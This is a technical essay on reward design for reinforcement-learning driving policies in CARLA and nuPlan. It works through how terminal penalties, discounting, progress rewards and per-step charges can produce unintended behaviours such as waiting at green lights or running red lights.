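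This would change if a designer used the same reward for a benchmark with the newer hazards. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, includes these hazards, and Shi and colleagues test their model on both Bench2Drive and longest6 v2. They give only examples of the terminal events, and failing to yield to an emergency vehicle is not among them. If the reward has no term for this, a policy could block an ambulance and still earn full reward.

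### Routes on which no car can earn 100 points

The fourth premise fails because a car has to cross a lane marking to change lanes, and the lane-centre factor is zero at the marking. If the car moves sideways at a steady rate, the factor falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, so it averages 0.5 over the manoeuvre. A 30-metre lane change on a one-kilometre route therefore lowers the return by 1.5 points. If the car must make one such change to reach its exit, its return cannot exceed 98.5.

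Leaderboard 2.0 includes accidents, parked vehicles and construction sites that block the lane. In the "two ways" versions, the car can get past only by entering the oncoming lane. According to the supplement to *Think2Drive*, the time window for passing is much shorter in the accident version than in the other two.

Suppose a car on a one-kilometre route takes 30 metres to move into the oncoming lane, drives 40 metres beside the obstacle and takes 30 metres to move back. It earns nothing for the 70 metres in the oncoming lane and half the usual points for the other 30 metres, which are in its own lane. The car loses 8.5 points during the manoeuvre, so the highest possible return is 91.5.

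Even on a route without lane changes, a very good policy can approach 100 points but is unlikely to reach it, because no real controller stays exactly on the centreline. A car that is always ten centimetres off-centre in a lane 3.5 metres wide loses nearly 6% of the reward it could earn outside intersections.

None of these deviations is an infraction under CARLA's published criteria, so they need not reduce the driving score, with the possible exception of driving in the oncoming lane. The criteria mention only driving off the road, but CARLA's results file also records "outside route lanes". If that check includes the oncoming lane, passing the obstacle also lowers the best possible score.

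### Why the best policy still finishes the route

The argument doesn't require a return of exactly 100, only that finishing the route earns more than any alternative. This is usually true because a soft penalty can never make the reward negative. Suppose the obstacle in the earlier example is halfway along the route. A car that stops behind it has a return of about 50 when the blocked rule ends the episode. A car that drives around it earns nothing for part of the manoeuvre, but then earns reward for the rest of the route and finishes with 91.5.

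Exceptions occur close to the destination. Suppose a car must change lanes to reach an exit ten metres before the end of a one-kilometre route. It gets a return of 98.5 if it changes lanes and finishes, but 99 if it stays in its lane and misses the exit. The policy with the highest return would therefore miss the exit and get a driving score of 99 instead of 100.

If a car can finish the route with a return of 100 − *L*, where *L* is the number of points lost to soft penalties, then the drive with the highest return misses at most *L* per cent of the route. That drive must earn at least 100 − *L* points, and no drive can earn more points than the percentage of the route it covers. In the exit example, the car can miss at most 1.5% of the route.

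The bound applies to route completion, not to the whole driving score. A car that runs a stop sign 99% of the way along the route has a return of 99, because its training episode ends there. On the benchmark it would continue to the finish and score 80. The policy with the highest return would normally stop at the sign, since doing so loses no points and lets the car earn the last one.

The fourth premise can therefore be weakened to the claim that, on every route, the drive with the highest return finishes without a terminal event. The conclusion then holds if that drive also avoids the three infractions that the reward leaves out. However, other road users can make some infractions impossible to avoid.

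### What discounting changes

Discounting largely corrects the reward's failure to penalize slow driving. On a one-kilometre route, driving at half of CaRL's average speed halves the discounted return, from about 4.6 points to 2.3. Discounting also removes the incentive to wait for a penalty to expire. A reward 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its original value, so continuing to drive for half the reward is much better than waiting.

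The pressure to drive fast differs from CARLA's speed check, which compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic. In CARLA, a newly placed vehicle has a speed limit of 30 km/h until it passes a speed sign. A CaRL policy receives less reward with each km/h above this limit, and none from 38 km/h. Other traffic in longest6 v2 can reach 80 km/h. If a route starts on a fast road, the policy with the highest return may drive slowly enough to lose driving score, even with discounting.

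Once rewards are discounted, the four premises also no longer describe what the training algorithm maximises. Discounting favours points collected sooner, so the best drive need not be the one that collects the most. For example, if a traffic light 42 metres ahead will turn red in 4.5 seconds, a car driving at the 30 km/h limit arrives too late and has to wait 20 seconds. At 38 km/h it gets through in time, but earns nothing on the way to the light.

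On a one-kilometre route with most of the distance still ahead, obeying the limit gives about 4.0 discounted points and speeding gives about 5.6 (ignoring the time needed to brake and accelerate). The policy with the highest discounted return therefore speeds, though speeding does not affect its driving score.

Under the exact conversion of the driving score, discounting made it worthwhile to run a red light to save 20 seconds. Under CaRL's reward, running the light ends the episode, and the policy would lose one point and all later progress. If it waits, it can still earn about 0.6 discounted points, so it waits.

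### Penalties that do not affect the driving score

Even where the argument works, it shows only that a policy with the highest possible return has a perfect driving score. A policy with a perfect driving score can still have a low return, because speeding, discomfort, driving off-centre and short times to collision reduce the return but not the driving score. A car that drives 8 km/h above the limit for the whole route, without committing an infraction, has a driving score of 100. Its return is close to zero, because it earns points only for the few metres before it reaches that speed. A car that never leaves its starting point has almost the same return but a driving score of 0.

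## Why the total reward should be finite

CaRL's reward can total at most 100 points for a route. Many earlier driving rewards have no such limit because they give the car points at every time step it is in a good state, such as travelling at the right speed in the middle of its lane. The return keeps growing as long as the episode lasts, so a car may get a higher return by prolonging a drive than by finishing it, which no benchmark rewards.

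### Waiting at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues found this problem in the reward of Roach. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained Roach as a teacher for programs that drive from camera images. Its reward is the sum of five terms:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus a sixth of the gap between actual and desired speed in m/s |
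| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre line of the planned route |
| Heading | −1 for each radian of difference from the route's direction |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes noticeably from one step to the next |
| Ending | −1 for leaving the route or standing still for more than 90 seconds; −1 minus the speed in m/s for a collision, a red light or a stop sign |

Only the speed term can be positive. The desired speed is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to zero as the car approaches an obstacle. A hand-written detector identifies obstacles, which include red lights. A car stopped at a red light is therefore at the desired speed and earns 1 point per step, as much as a car driving perfectly. If it stays stopped when the light turns green, it earns 0.

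Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green for a short time. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach, a policy trained for about 2 million time steps stood still at a green light until it turned red again. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the final policies still slowed down before green lights. In one example the car approached at 4 m/s, slowed to 3 m/s near the light and accelerated to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down raises the chance of catching the next red. The car loses only a sixth of a point per step by slowing down on a clear road, while at a long red light it can collect full reward for hundreds of steps.

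A car can earn more reward by waiting than by finishing its route. Suppose the route is one kilometre long, the episode ends at the destination, and a light on the way is red for 40 seconds and green for 10. Driving the route at 6 m/s takes 167 seconds and earns at most 1,667 points. A car that stays at the light earns 400 points during each red phase and nothing during each green one, or 8 points per second on average. After three and a half minutes, it has earned more than the car that finished.

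The rule against standing still does little to prevent waiting. The car only has to exceed 0.1 m/s once every 90 seconds, and a single step at 0.2 m/s moves it two centimetres. With one metre of free road, it can keep waiting for 75 minutes and collect about 36,000 points. Adding a point for every metre travelled would not solve the problem either. Finishing the drive would then earn 2,667 points, and a waiting car would collect more than that after five and a half minutes.

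Discounting reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With a discount factor of 0.99, 1 point per step is worth at most 100 points in total, however long the episode. Suppose the last traffic light is 60 metres before the destination and will stay green for three more seconds. Driving on earns ten seconds of reward, worth about 63 discounted points. Waiting earns nothing for three seconds and then full reward for 40 seconds, worth about 73 discounted points, so the policy with the highest discounted return waits.

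Zhang and colleagues' own training avoids this comparison because the car gets a new random destination whenever it reaches the old one. Arriving never stops the reward, so a flawless driver usually gains nothing by sitting through a green light. But a poor driver can gain by waiting. If a half-trained policy would drive well for five seconds and then crash at 6 m/s, driving is worth about 35 discounted points, while waiting out five seconds of green and then a red phase is worth about 60. In this setting, waiting is mainly a local optimum, which fits with many training runs having escaped it.

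Even so, Roach's reward gives no incentive to make progress along the route. A minute spent waiting at a red light earns as much reward as a minute of perfect driving, although only the driving increases route completion.

Zhang and colleagues themselves doubted the speed term. Roach slowed down on multi-lane roads for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, which the detector had treated as obstacles during training. It also tended to collide after right turns, because the detector did not cover vehicles and pedestrians on the right. They suggested a better detector, or a reward computed directly from the simulator's state. A better detector alone would not have stopped the waiting at green lights, since the detector is already correct about red lights.

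### Going in circles

Rewards for progress can have the same flaw. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a few positions in a row. An agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward then gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point, and enough round trips gain more than reaching the goal does. If the designer also deducts 3 points for every move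 away from the goal, each round trip loses 2 points and the agent has no incentive to go back and forth.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the same loophole with an agent that circles to collect progress reward and never arrives. They also suggest a test for when a trained policy does something undesirable. The designer estimates the return of that drive and of a version changed only enough to remove the behaviour. If the original drive has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

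They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed, possibly because designers had already removed them by trial and error, which all eight groups that described their design process had used. The test depends on somebody noticing the behaviour first, and a car that slows from 4 to 3 m/s is easy to miss, unlike one that stands at a green light.

### Why progress can only pay out once

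Write *C* for the percentage of the route completed so far. If the reward for each step is the change in *C*, the intermediate values cancel, just as they do when the reward is the change in the driving score:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} (C_{t+1} - C_t) = C_N - C_0$$

The car starts at 0% of the route and cannot complete more than 100%, so the total reward is at most 100 points, no matter how long the drive takes or how much the car wanders.

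Gains and losses cancel only if going back loses as much reward as going forward earned. Randløv and Alstrøm's first reward counted only the gains, so its total had no upper limit. Signed progress could be exploited in CaRL too, because the soft penalties multiply it. On a one-kilometre route, a car could drive ten metres forward along the centre of its lane and earn 1 point. If it then reversed along the lane marking, where the penalty factor is zero, it would lose nothing and could earn the same point again.

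The safer rule is to reward each stretch only the first time the car covers it. This also stops the car from collecting repeated rewards by circling a small roundabout, which it could do without reversing or straying 30 metres from its route.

The limit also requires that no other term add points indefinitely and that the route not grow during the episode. If the car received a new destination after each arrival, as in Roach, a progress reward would add another 100 points every time.

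That last case would probably be harmless, because the car could collect the unlimited total only by driving on and would have no reason to stall. A finite total can also fail to prevent stalling. If the episode in the traffic-light example had a five-minute limit, no policy could earn more than 3,000 points, but waiting would still earn 2,400 and finishing only 1,667. A finite total is therefore a good rule of thumb, but the more important property of CaRL's reward is that a stationary car earns nothing.

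### A goal rather than a hint

The change in route completion looks like a well-known kind of harmless hint. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policies. Their answer uses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the extra reward is

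$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem holds that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too, because the hint shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount.

The potential can be any function of the state, so a poor choice may slow learning down but cannot change what is optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the problem, any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies. (They allow one other change, the positive linear rescaling familiar from utility theory.)

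The theorem needs care when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the hints over an episode of *N* steps. Everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\text{return with hints} = \text{return without hints} + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the starting state is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best. But the policy influences where the episode ends, so the potential of the final state can affect which policy is best.

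Grześ gives an example with two possible endings, one with a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If an agent such as the car can reach either in one step, the hints make the second ending look better for any discount factor above about 0.1. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The last step then cancels everything the potential has contributed along the way.

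Applied to driving, this shows why route completion in CaRL cannot be a neutral hint. Let the potential be the percentage of the route completed, and ignore discounting and penalties:

| Drive | Progress points | Taken back at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the route | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Never starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correction, the hints don't favor any of the three drives. They are useful only when added to a true reward, and CaRL has no source of points besides route completion. Its reward leaves out the correction, so the car keeps its points and the total measures how far it got. Route completion is then the objective itself, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is the right one. Showing that it agrees with the driving score requires a separate argument, such as the four premises examined earlier.

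To guarantee that the reward and the driving score have the same optimum, a designer could give the whole driving score at the last step and use route completion as a temporary reward that is subtracted at the end. A car that finished the route after hitting one vehicle would collect 100 points on the way, then lose them at the end and receive its driving score of 60, for a total of 60. However, the collision would reduce the car's reward only at the end of the drive. CaRL ends the episode at the collision, so the loss comes immediately.

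### What the limit does not fix

A finite reward can still have local optima. Jaeger and colleagues created such a reward when they adapted CaRL's reward more closely to nuPlan's score. This version adds separate points for keeping a safe time to collision, obeying the speed limit and driving comfortably, with the same weights as nuPlan's score, instead of multiplying progress by penalties.

A scene has a fixed length, so the total reward is finite. But a stationary car would get 11/16 of the available points, because it satisfies every criterion except progress, which has 5/16 of the weight. An untrained policy that starts to drive could lose those points.

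In nuPlan, training escaped this local optimum. The car starts each scene at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the policy cannot avoid driving, and standing still can lead to a collision with traffic that does not react. In preliminary experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made the policy worse. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this reward only for maximizing the score in nuPlan.

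Another drawback comes from measuring progress in percentages, which makes a metre worth more on a short route:

| Route length | Points per metre | Cost of a 30-metre lane change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 | 15 points |
| 1 km | 0.1 | 1.5 points |
| 2 km | 0.05 | 0.75 points |

The same manoeuvre can therefore lose little reward on one route and much more on another. A terminal penalty of 1 point equals the reward for one metre of a 100-metre route, but for 20 metres of a two-kilometre one. This matters little in CaRL's CARLA training, where the generated routes are all about one kilometre long. Percentages also have the advantage of matching the benchmark, which gives every route the same weight whatever its length. If the reward counted metres, a two-kilometre route would contribute twice as much to the average return as a one-kilometre route.

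### When the points run out

The most serious drawback of a fixed total reward is that once the car has collected all of it, the car has no further progress to lose by crashing. In nuPlan, the scene continues after the car finishes its route, so a late crash can still ruin the closed-loop score. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained with this reward drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions.

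Their solution is the survival bonus, which pays 0.4 points for every step the car survives and leaves at most 40 points for progress.

Suppose a car finishes its route without penalties after 100 steps and hits another vehicle at step 120. Without the bonus, it would keep its 100 progress points, minus any terminal penalty. With the bonus, it gets 40 points for progress and 48 for survival, so it loses 12 points by crashing. The bonus therefore gives the car a reason to stay safe, but a much weaker one than the metric does. A crash one second before the end reduces the reward by only about 4 points, while an at-fault collision with a vehicle at any time reduces the closed-loop score to zero.

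A parked car also receives the bonus. It earns no progress points, but it collects 150 × 0.4 = 60 of the 100 points if nothing ends the episode. Little in nuPlan would end it, because the rule against standing still does not apply there and collisions do not count while the car is stationary. In most scenes, however, the parked car's closed-loop score would be zero, because the metric requires at least 20% of the human driver's progress.

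The best policy is still to finish the route and survive, which earns all 100 points, but a policy that cannot yet do so can be better off standing still. A car that progresses steadily and would finish exactly at the end of the scene has earned 60 points after nine seconds. If it usually crashes before then, it would earn more by standing still, which would earn nothing without the bonus.

In nuPlan, the total bonus is finite because each scene lasts a fixed 15 seconds. A car that arrives early keeps receiving the bonus until the scene ends, so it has no reason to delay. In CARLA, arriving ends the episode, so a constant bonus per step would again reward a car for waiting at green lights.

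## Ending the episode compared with charging for each violation or each step

In CaRL's training a collision ends the episode, while on the benchmark the car drives on with a lower score. A designer could follow the benchmark more closely by deducting points and letting the car continue. The designer could also deduct points at every step while a violation lasts, or reduce the reward for progress, as CaRL's soft penalties do. All of these methods penalize violations, but they can lead to different optimal policies, particularly when the training algorithm discounts later rewards.

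### What each penalty costs the car

Suppose a car can either obey a rule or break it. Let *V*ₒ be the reward it can still collect if it obeys, and *V*ᵦ the reward it could collect after breaking the rule if there were no penalty. Without discounting, the conditions for obeying to be the better choice are:

| Penalty | Reward after breaking the rule | Obeying is better if |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode and deduct *T* | −*T* | *V*ₒ > −*T* |
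| Deduct *c* once and continue | *V*ᵦ − *c* | *c* > *V*ᵦ − *V*ₒ |
| Deduct *c* at each of *n* steps | *V*ᵦ − *nc* | *nc* > *V*ᵦ − *V*ₒ |
| Multiply progress by *p* for a while | *V*ᵦ − (1 − *p*)*M* | (1 − *p*)*M* > *V*ᵦ − *V*ₒ |

In the last row, *M* is the number of points the car would normally earn while the factor applies.

*V*ᵦ does not appear in the condition for ending the episode, because the car can't collect any progress the violation would have made possible. With the other penalties, the designer has to know roughly how much a car can gain by breaking the rule. Running a red light gains no progress if rewards are undiscounted, so any positive penalty is enough. Forcing a way past another vehicle to reach an exit may gain half the route, and the penalty then has to be larger than that gain.

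With CaRL's terminal penalty of 1, a car that crashes after 10% of its route loses the remaining 90 points plus 1, or 91. A car that crashes at 99% loses only 2. Under CARLA's 2.0 rule, the driving score falls by 40 points in both cases if the car hits one vehicle and then finishes the route. A collision therefore loses more points in training than on the benchmark up to 61% of the route, and fewer after that. Avoiding the collision is still better at every point, so the best policy doesn't change, but a policy that cannot avoid every collision gains much more reward by preventing early ones than late ones.

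A single penalty of 40 points would match the benchmark for a car that finishes the route. But a partly trained policy often hits something and then gets stuck. If this happens at 10% of the route, the driving score is 6, but the return is 10 − 40 = −30, which is worse than the return of 0 for a car that stays parked.

Per-step penalties suit violations that last, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, because the total penalty grows with the violation's duration. Multiplying the reward by a factor also suits them, but the loss then grows with the distance covered. A CaRL car that exceeds the speed limit by 4 km/h earns half the usual reward, so it loses 5 points if it speeds for 100 metres of a one-kilometre route.

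### When a car gains by ending the episode

Ending an episode is a punishment only if the car would have earned positive total reward in the rest of it. If no step reward is negative, further steps cannot lower the car's total reward, whereas ending the episode stops it from earning more and may incur the terminal penalty *T*. Ending early is therefore never better, with or without discounting, unless the car cannot continue without soon incurring a larger terminal penalty. In CaRL, a car can usually avoid that larger penalty by standing still until the blocked rule ends the episode, which carries no terminal penalty.

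Penalties per step can reverse this. Suppose a reward deducts 0.1 points for every step at a standstill, and a car with 20 points of progress left reaches a light that will stay red for 30 seconds. Waiting takes 300 steps and loses 30 points, so obeying the light and finishing the route yields −10. If a crash deducts 1 point and ends the episode, the policy with the highest return crashes.

In this example, crashing is better than waiting when the wait exceeds 21 seconds. Discounting makes the problem worse because the charges come first and the progress later. With CaRL's discount factor and average speed, crashing is better if the wait exceeds about five seconds.

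A larger crash penalty would help, but the designer would have to make it large enough to outweigh the penalties accumulated over the longest possible wait. It is better not to penalize the car for time spent waiting at a red light.

CaRL's soft penalties cannot create this incentive, because they never make the reward negative:

$$0 \;\le\; RC_t \times \prod p_t \;\le\; RC_t$$

At its average speed of 16.4 km/h, CaRL earns about 0.046 points per step on a one-kilometre route. Multiplying this by a factor of 0.5 reduces it to 0.023. Subtracting a charge of 0.1 gives −0.054, so the car loses points by driving on. A smaller charge has the same problem, since any fixed charge exceeds the reward for progress if the car is slow enough.

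A weakness of factors is that the reward cannot fall below zero, so when one factor is already zero, further violations do not lower the reward at that moment. A CaRL car on the sidewalk, for example, loses no more reward by speeding, whereas a separate charge for speeding would still lower its reward.

### Red lights and the discount factor

Discounting made it worthwhile to run a red light under the exact conversion of the driving score, and it can do the same under a one-time penalty. With CaRL's settings, a one-kilometre route is worth 4.6 discounted points, but a 30-second wait beforehand reduces that to about 0.2 (ignoring the time to brake and accelerate).

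If running the light loses the car 1 point and the episode continues, the car gets 3.6 points by running it and 0.2 by waiting. The policy with the highest discounted return therefore runs the light. A 1-point deduction makes waiting the better choice only if the wait is shorter than about 2.5 seconds. If running the light ends the episode, as in CaRL, the car waits. It would wait even with no terminal penalty, because 0.2 is more than the 0 it would get by running the light.

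A discount factor closer to 1 does not necessarily make a one-time charge more effective. The table gives the smallest charge that makes a 30-second wait worthwhile at the start of a one-kilometre route:

| Discount factor | Future progress if the car drives on | Future progress after the wait | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.999 | 40.5 | 30.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.9999 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 2.7 |
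| 1 | 100 | 100 | any positive amount |

At 0.999 the car loses a smaller share of its future reward by waiting, but that future reward is much larger. Ending the episode makes waiting optimal in every row.

*CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) trains a driving policy with PPO on CARLA routes without other traffic, starting with routes of 10 to 20 metres and ending with routes of 100 to 150 metres. Running a red light incurs a one-time penalty of 8 points, and the drive continues. In the last stage of training, reaching the destination of a 130-metre route earns a bonus of 1,352 points.

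Suppose a light is halfway along that route, ten seconds from the destination at the program's target speed. With CORAL's discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps per second, the bonus is worth 181 points to a car that drives through the red light and 24 to one that waits ten seconds. The difference is almost twenty times the charge. Saleem and Kim limit the reward at each step to between −10 and 10, so they could not have raised the charge much without changing that limit.

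The trained policy ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met in eight towns, or 35%. This is what one would expect if the charge is too small, but it doesn't prove that. CORAL also rewards stopping correctly and moving off on green, which the calculation leaves out, and Saleem and Kim did not test other charges. Their success rate would not reveal the problem, because it counts whether the car arrives, not whether it runs red lights. In the training town, the policy reached its destination in 99% of episodes but ran 71 of 176 red lights.

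Ending the episode does not solve every problem that discounting causes. Suppose a car has covered 100 metres of a one-kilometre route and must leave the highway in another 100 metres. The exit lane moves at 16.4 km/h and the next lane at twice that speed, and there will be no gap to join the queue later. If the car queues, it collects about 4.6 discounted points over the rest of the route. If it takes the faster lane, it collects about 6.1 before it misses the exit. The policy with the highest discounted return therefore misses the exit and gets a driving score of about 20, whereas queueing could have earned 100.

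Missed highway exits are one of CaRL's two main failures in CARLA. Jaeger and colleagues link wrong turns to their decision to show the planned route only inside intersections. This is plausible because far fewer cars left the route when the picture showed all of it, but the incentive in this example could also contribute.

The claim that CaRL's reward and the driving score share an optimum is about the undiscounted reward, and it holds only partly with discounting. Ending the episode after a violation still makes obeying optimal if the car can't collect more reward before the episode ends than it would by obeying for the rest of the route. Red lights meet this condition because running one ends the episode immediately. Missing an exit may not, since the car can gain reward from being in the wrong lane for several seconds before the episode ends. With a one-time penalty of 1 point instead,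 the reward and the driving score would no longer share an optimum even at an ordinary red light.

### How large a failure penalty has to be

In general, the delay between a bad decision and its punishment also determines how large a penalty must be. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that must never enter certain failure states. It divides all other states into the viability kernel, from which the system can avoid failure forever, and those from which failure is unavoidable. A car too close to a wall to stop is in the second group even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

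They proved that a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure whenever this is possible. The policy is also the best of all the safe policies for the original task, so the penalty costs no performance. With a discount factor γ, any penalty above the following threshold is enough:

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{K}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{K+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

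*K* is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering a doomed state and failing. *R*ᵤ is the highest step reward available in a doomed state. *R*ₒᵤₜ is the highest reward for any action that leads to a doomed state or is taken in one. *R*ᵢₙ is the lowest reward for any action that keeps the system safe. *V*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest return that the best safe policy gets from any safe state.

The first term in the brackets is the reward the system can earn before it fails. Subtracting *V*ₘᵢₙ accounts for the value it gives up by failing. Dividing by γ to the power *K* compensates for the discounting of the penalty, which is why the threshold grows quickly with the delay.

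The formula can be applied to a simplified version of CaRL, with a top speed of 30 km/h on a one-kilometre route and safe states in which the car may have nothing left to earn:

| Longest time from doomed to crashed | Penalty that guarantees safety |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.0 |
| 5 seconds | 5.7 |
| 10 seconds | 14.7 |

CaRL's terminal penalty of 1 for a collision is below all of these thresholds. The best policy may still avoid crashing, because the threshold is sufficient but often higher than necessary. In the two-second case, no penalty would be needed if every safe state were worth at least 1.7 discounted points. The guarantee fails when a car's discounted future reward is small, such as when it has to wait a long time before it can move.

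These figures assume that the crash ends the episode. Massiani and colleagues note that the threshold must be higher if the system can continue after failing, because it can then earn more reward. In the simplified example, a one-time penalty would have to rise from 2.0 to about 10.3 for the same two-second delay.

Two further examples by Massiani and colleagues show how the step rewards affect the threshold. In one, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per unit while falling off. If the fall takes one unit of time, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed about 4.4 in their main setting. If the fall takes three units, their formula gives a threshold of about 39. The robot loses points while it stays safe, which gives it the same reason to fail as the car that loses points while waiting at a red light.

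The other example is a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 for reaching the right orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. With a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude, even at a speed that makes failure unavoidable, the penalty has to be 111. With charges for high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be at least 136. The discount factor here is only 0.6, so the figures themselves don't carry over to driving.

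CaRL avoids the second of these problems because its step rewards are never negative. It still has the first problem, since a car that can no longer prevent a crash keeps earning points for progress until it hits something.

Although no penalty is too large in theory, Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large one can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems in practice, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. They also advise penalising the earlier of two linked states if both lead to failure. CaRL's time-to-collision penalty similarly reduces the reward up to a second before a predicted collision, though many of the cars it penalises can still brake or swerve.

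Driving in CARLA does not meet the theorem's assumptions that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that there is a limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. The proof also uses exact values for all states, and Massiani and colleagues point out that the argument no longer holds when a neural network estimates them. They hope to extend the result to random disturbances by considering only states from which a policy can avoid failure whatever happens. If there are no such states, they expect failure penalties to harm the policy. There may well be none on a road where another driver can always hit the car.

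Penalties also work badly if the designer wants to allow a small risk. Massiani and colleagues construct a problem in which the best permitted policy takes a risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes the risk, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every frequency gives the same return, so nothing leads the training algorithm to choose 10%.

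### A reward with factors, charges and an ending

In one recent design for nuPlan, the car loses even the reward it earned shortly before a crash. Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, trained a policy from recorded human drives without letting it practise in a simulator. The policy plans 3.2 seconds at a time, or 32 steps. If the planned path leads to a collision or takes the car more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole path gets −5 points and the algorithm counts nothing after it. Otherwise, the reward for each step *h* is

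$$r_h = p_h \prod_k f_h^k - c_h^{\text{area}} - c_h^{\text{ttc}}$$

where *p* is progress along the route, each *f* is a factor for one aspect of the driving, and the two *c* terms are charges for nearly leaving the road and nearly colliding.

Suppose a car makes good progress for three seconds and then hits something. In CaRL, it keeps the points for those three seconds, but under this reward it loses them because the −5 replaces the total for the path. In terms of the penalty theorem, the car earns nothing in a doomed state if the crash happens within the same path, so a smaller penalty is enough.

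The comfort factor cannot fall below 0.5, and the other five cannot fall below 0.1. Selim and colleagues chose these limits so that poor driving reduces the reward for progress without reversing it. Because no factor reaches zero, a second fault still lowers the reward, unlike in CaRL. But a car going the wrong way can still earn a tenth of the usual reward.

The two charges can make the reward negative, because they apply when the factors have already reduced the reward for progress, and even a small charge may exceed what is left. If the charges exceeded the reward for progress by more than about 0.18 points per step throughout a path, the discounted total would be below −5, and crashing would be better unless the drive after that path earned enough reward to make up the difference. But Selim and colleagues also penalise the policy for departing from the recorded human drives, so it has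 little opportunity to exploit this loophole.

Their results do not show how much the penalties matter, because they compared training methods, not rewards. On the non-reactive nuPlan test Val14, a policy that only imitated the recordings averaged 89.8, and training with the reward gave 89.4. The score rose to 91.3 only when they also kept the planned paths compatible with the recorded movements of other road users.

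### Stuck cars and time limits

Ending the episode when a car cannot move forward can punish or benefit the car, depending on the reward. CaRL ends the episode after a car stands still for 90 seconds, so the car loses any reward it could still have earned. If the reward subtracted a penalty at every step, the same rule would spare the car further penalties.

Jaeger and colleagues' reimplementation of Think2Drive avoids this by treating a long standstill as a time limit, so a car that is losing points does not gain by standing still until the episode is cut off.

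Under this reward, a policy that has not yet learned to drive fast enough can still gain by leaving the route. On a clear road with a 60 km/h limit, a stationary car loses about 0.78 points per step, and it has to reach roughly 12 km/h before it stops losing points. Straying more than 15 metres from the route ends the episode and deducts only one point.

CORAL charges the car for idling, then ends the episode without a further penalty. In the last stage of training, the charge starts after 1.25 seconds of standing or crawling and grows to 0.75 points per step over the next four seconds. It does not apply at red lights, which removes the incentive to crash while waiting there. The episode ends after 6.5 seconds at a standstill. Saleem and Kim add no penalty at that point because the idle charge has already been accumulating.

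By then the idle penalties total about 49 points, or 20 after discounting. A crash subtracts 60 points, so a stuck car would not gain by crashing. A car that stands in its lane facing the right way also earns up to 1 point per step for following the route, which is more than the idle penalty. Its reward stays positive, so it loses future reward when the episode ends. A car that has spun round to face the wrong way receives negative reward, so ending the episode stops its losses.

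CORAL's actual time limit is 250 seconds, and reaching it deducts 10 points, but this can hardly influence the policy. At the start of an episode, discounting reduces the penalty to almost nothing. The observation also contains no clock, so the policy cannot base its actions on how much time is left.

Unlike its policy, CaRL's value function receives the remaining time, the time until the blocked rule applies, and the time left on the time-to-collision and comfort penalties. This lets the value function account for a sudden loss of reward without giving the policy a timer it could use to wait out a penalty.

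The incentives are harder to predict when a reward only adds and deducts points. Khanzada and Kwon (2026), in *Dreaming Across Towns*, trained driving programs in two CARLA towns and tested them in two others, with no other traffic. Their reward deducts 500 points for a collision, which also ends the episode, and adds 200 for reaching the goal. At every step, it adds points for progress and deducts points for driving off the road or in the wrong lane, for distance from the planned path, and for driving faster or slower than 5 m/s.

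Leaving out progress, direction and discounting, these are the costs of four ways to fail:

| How the episode ends | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Collision | 500 |
| One second off the road, at least 1.5 m from the planned path | 850 |
| Ten seconds at a standstill in the right lane | at least 1,400 |
| Three seconds in the wrong lane, at least 1.5 m from the planned path | 2,550 |

A collision has by far the largest single deduction, but it loses less reward overall than any other way of failing. A car that stands still loses as much in about 3.6 seconds as it would by crashing.

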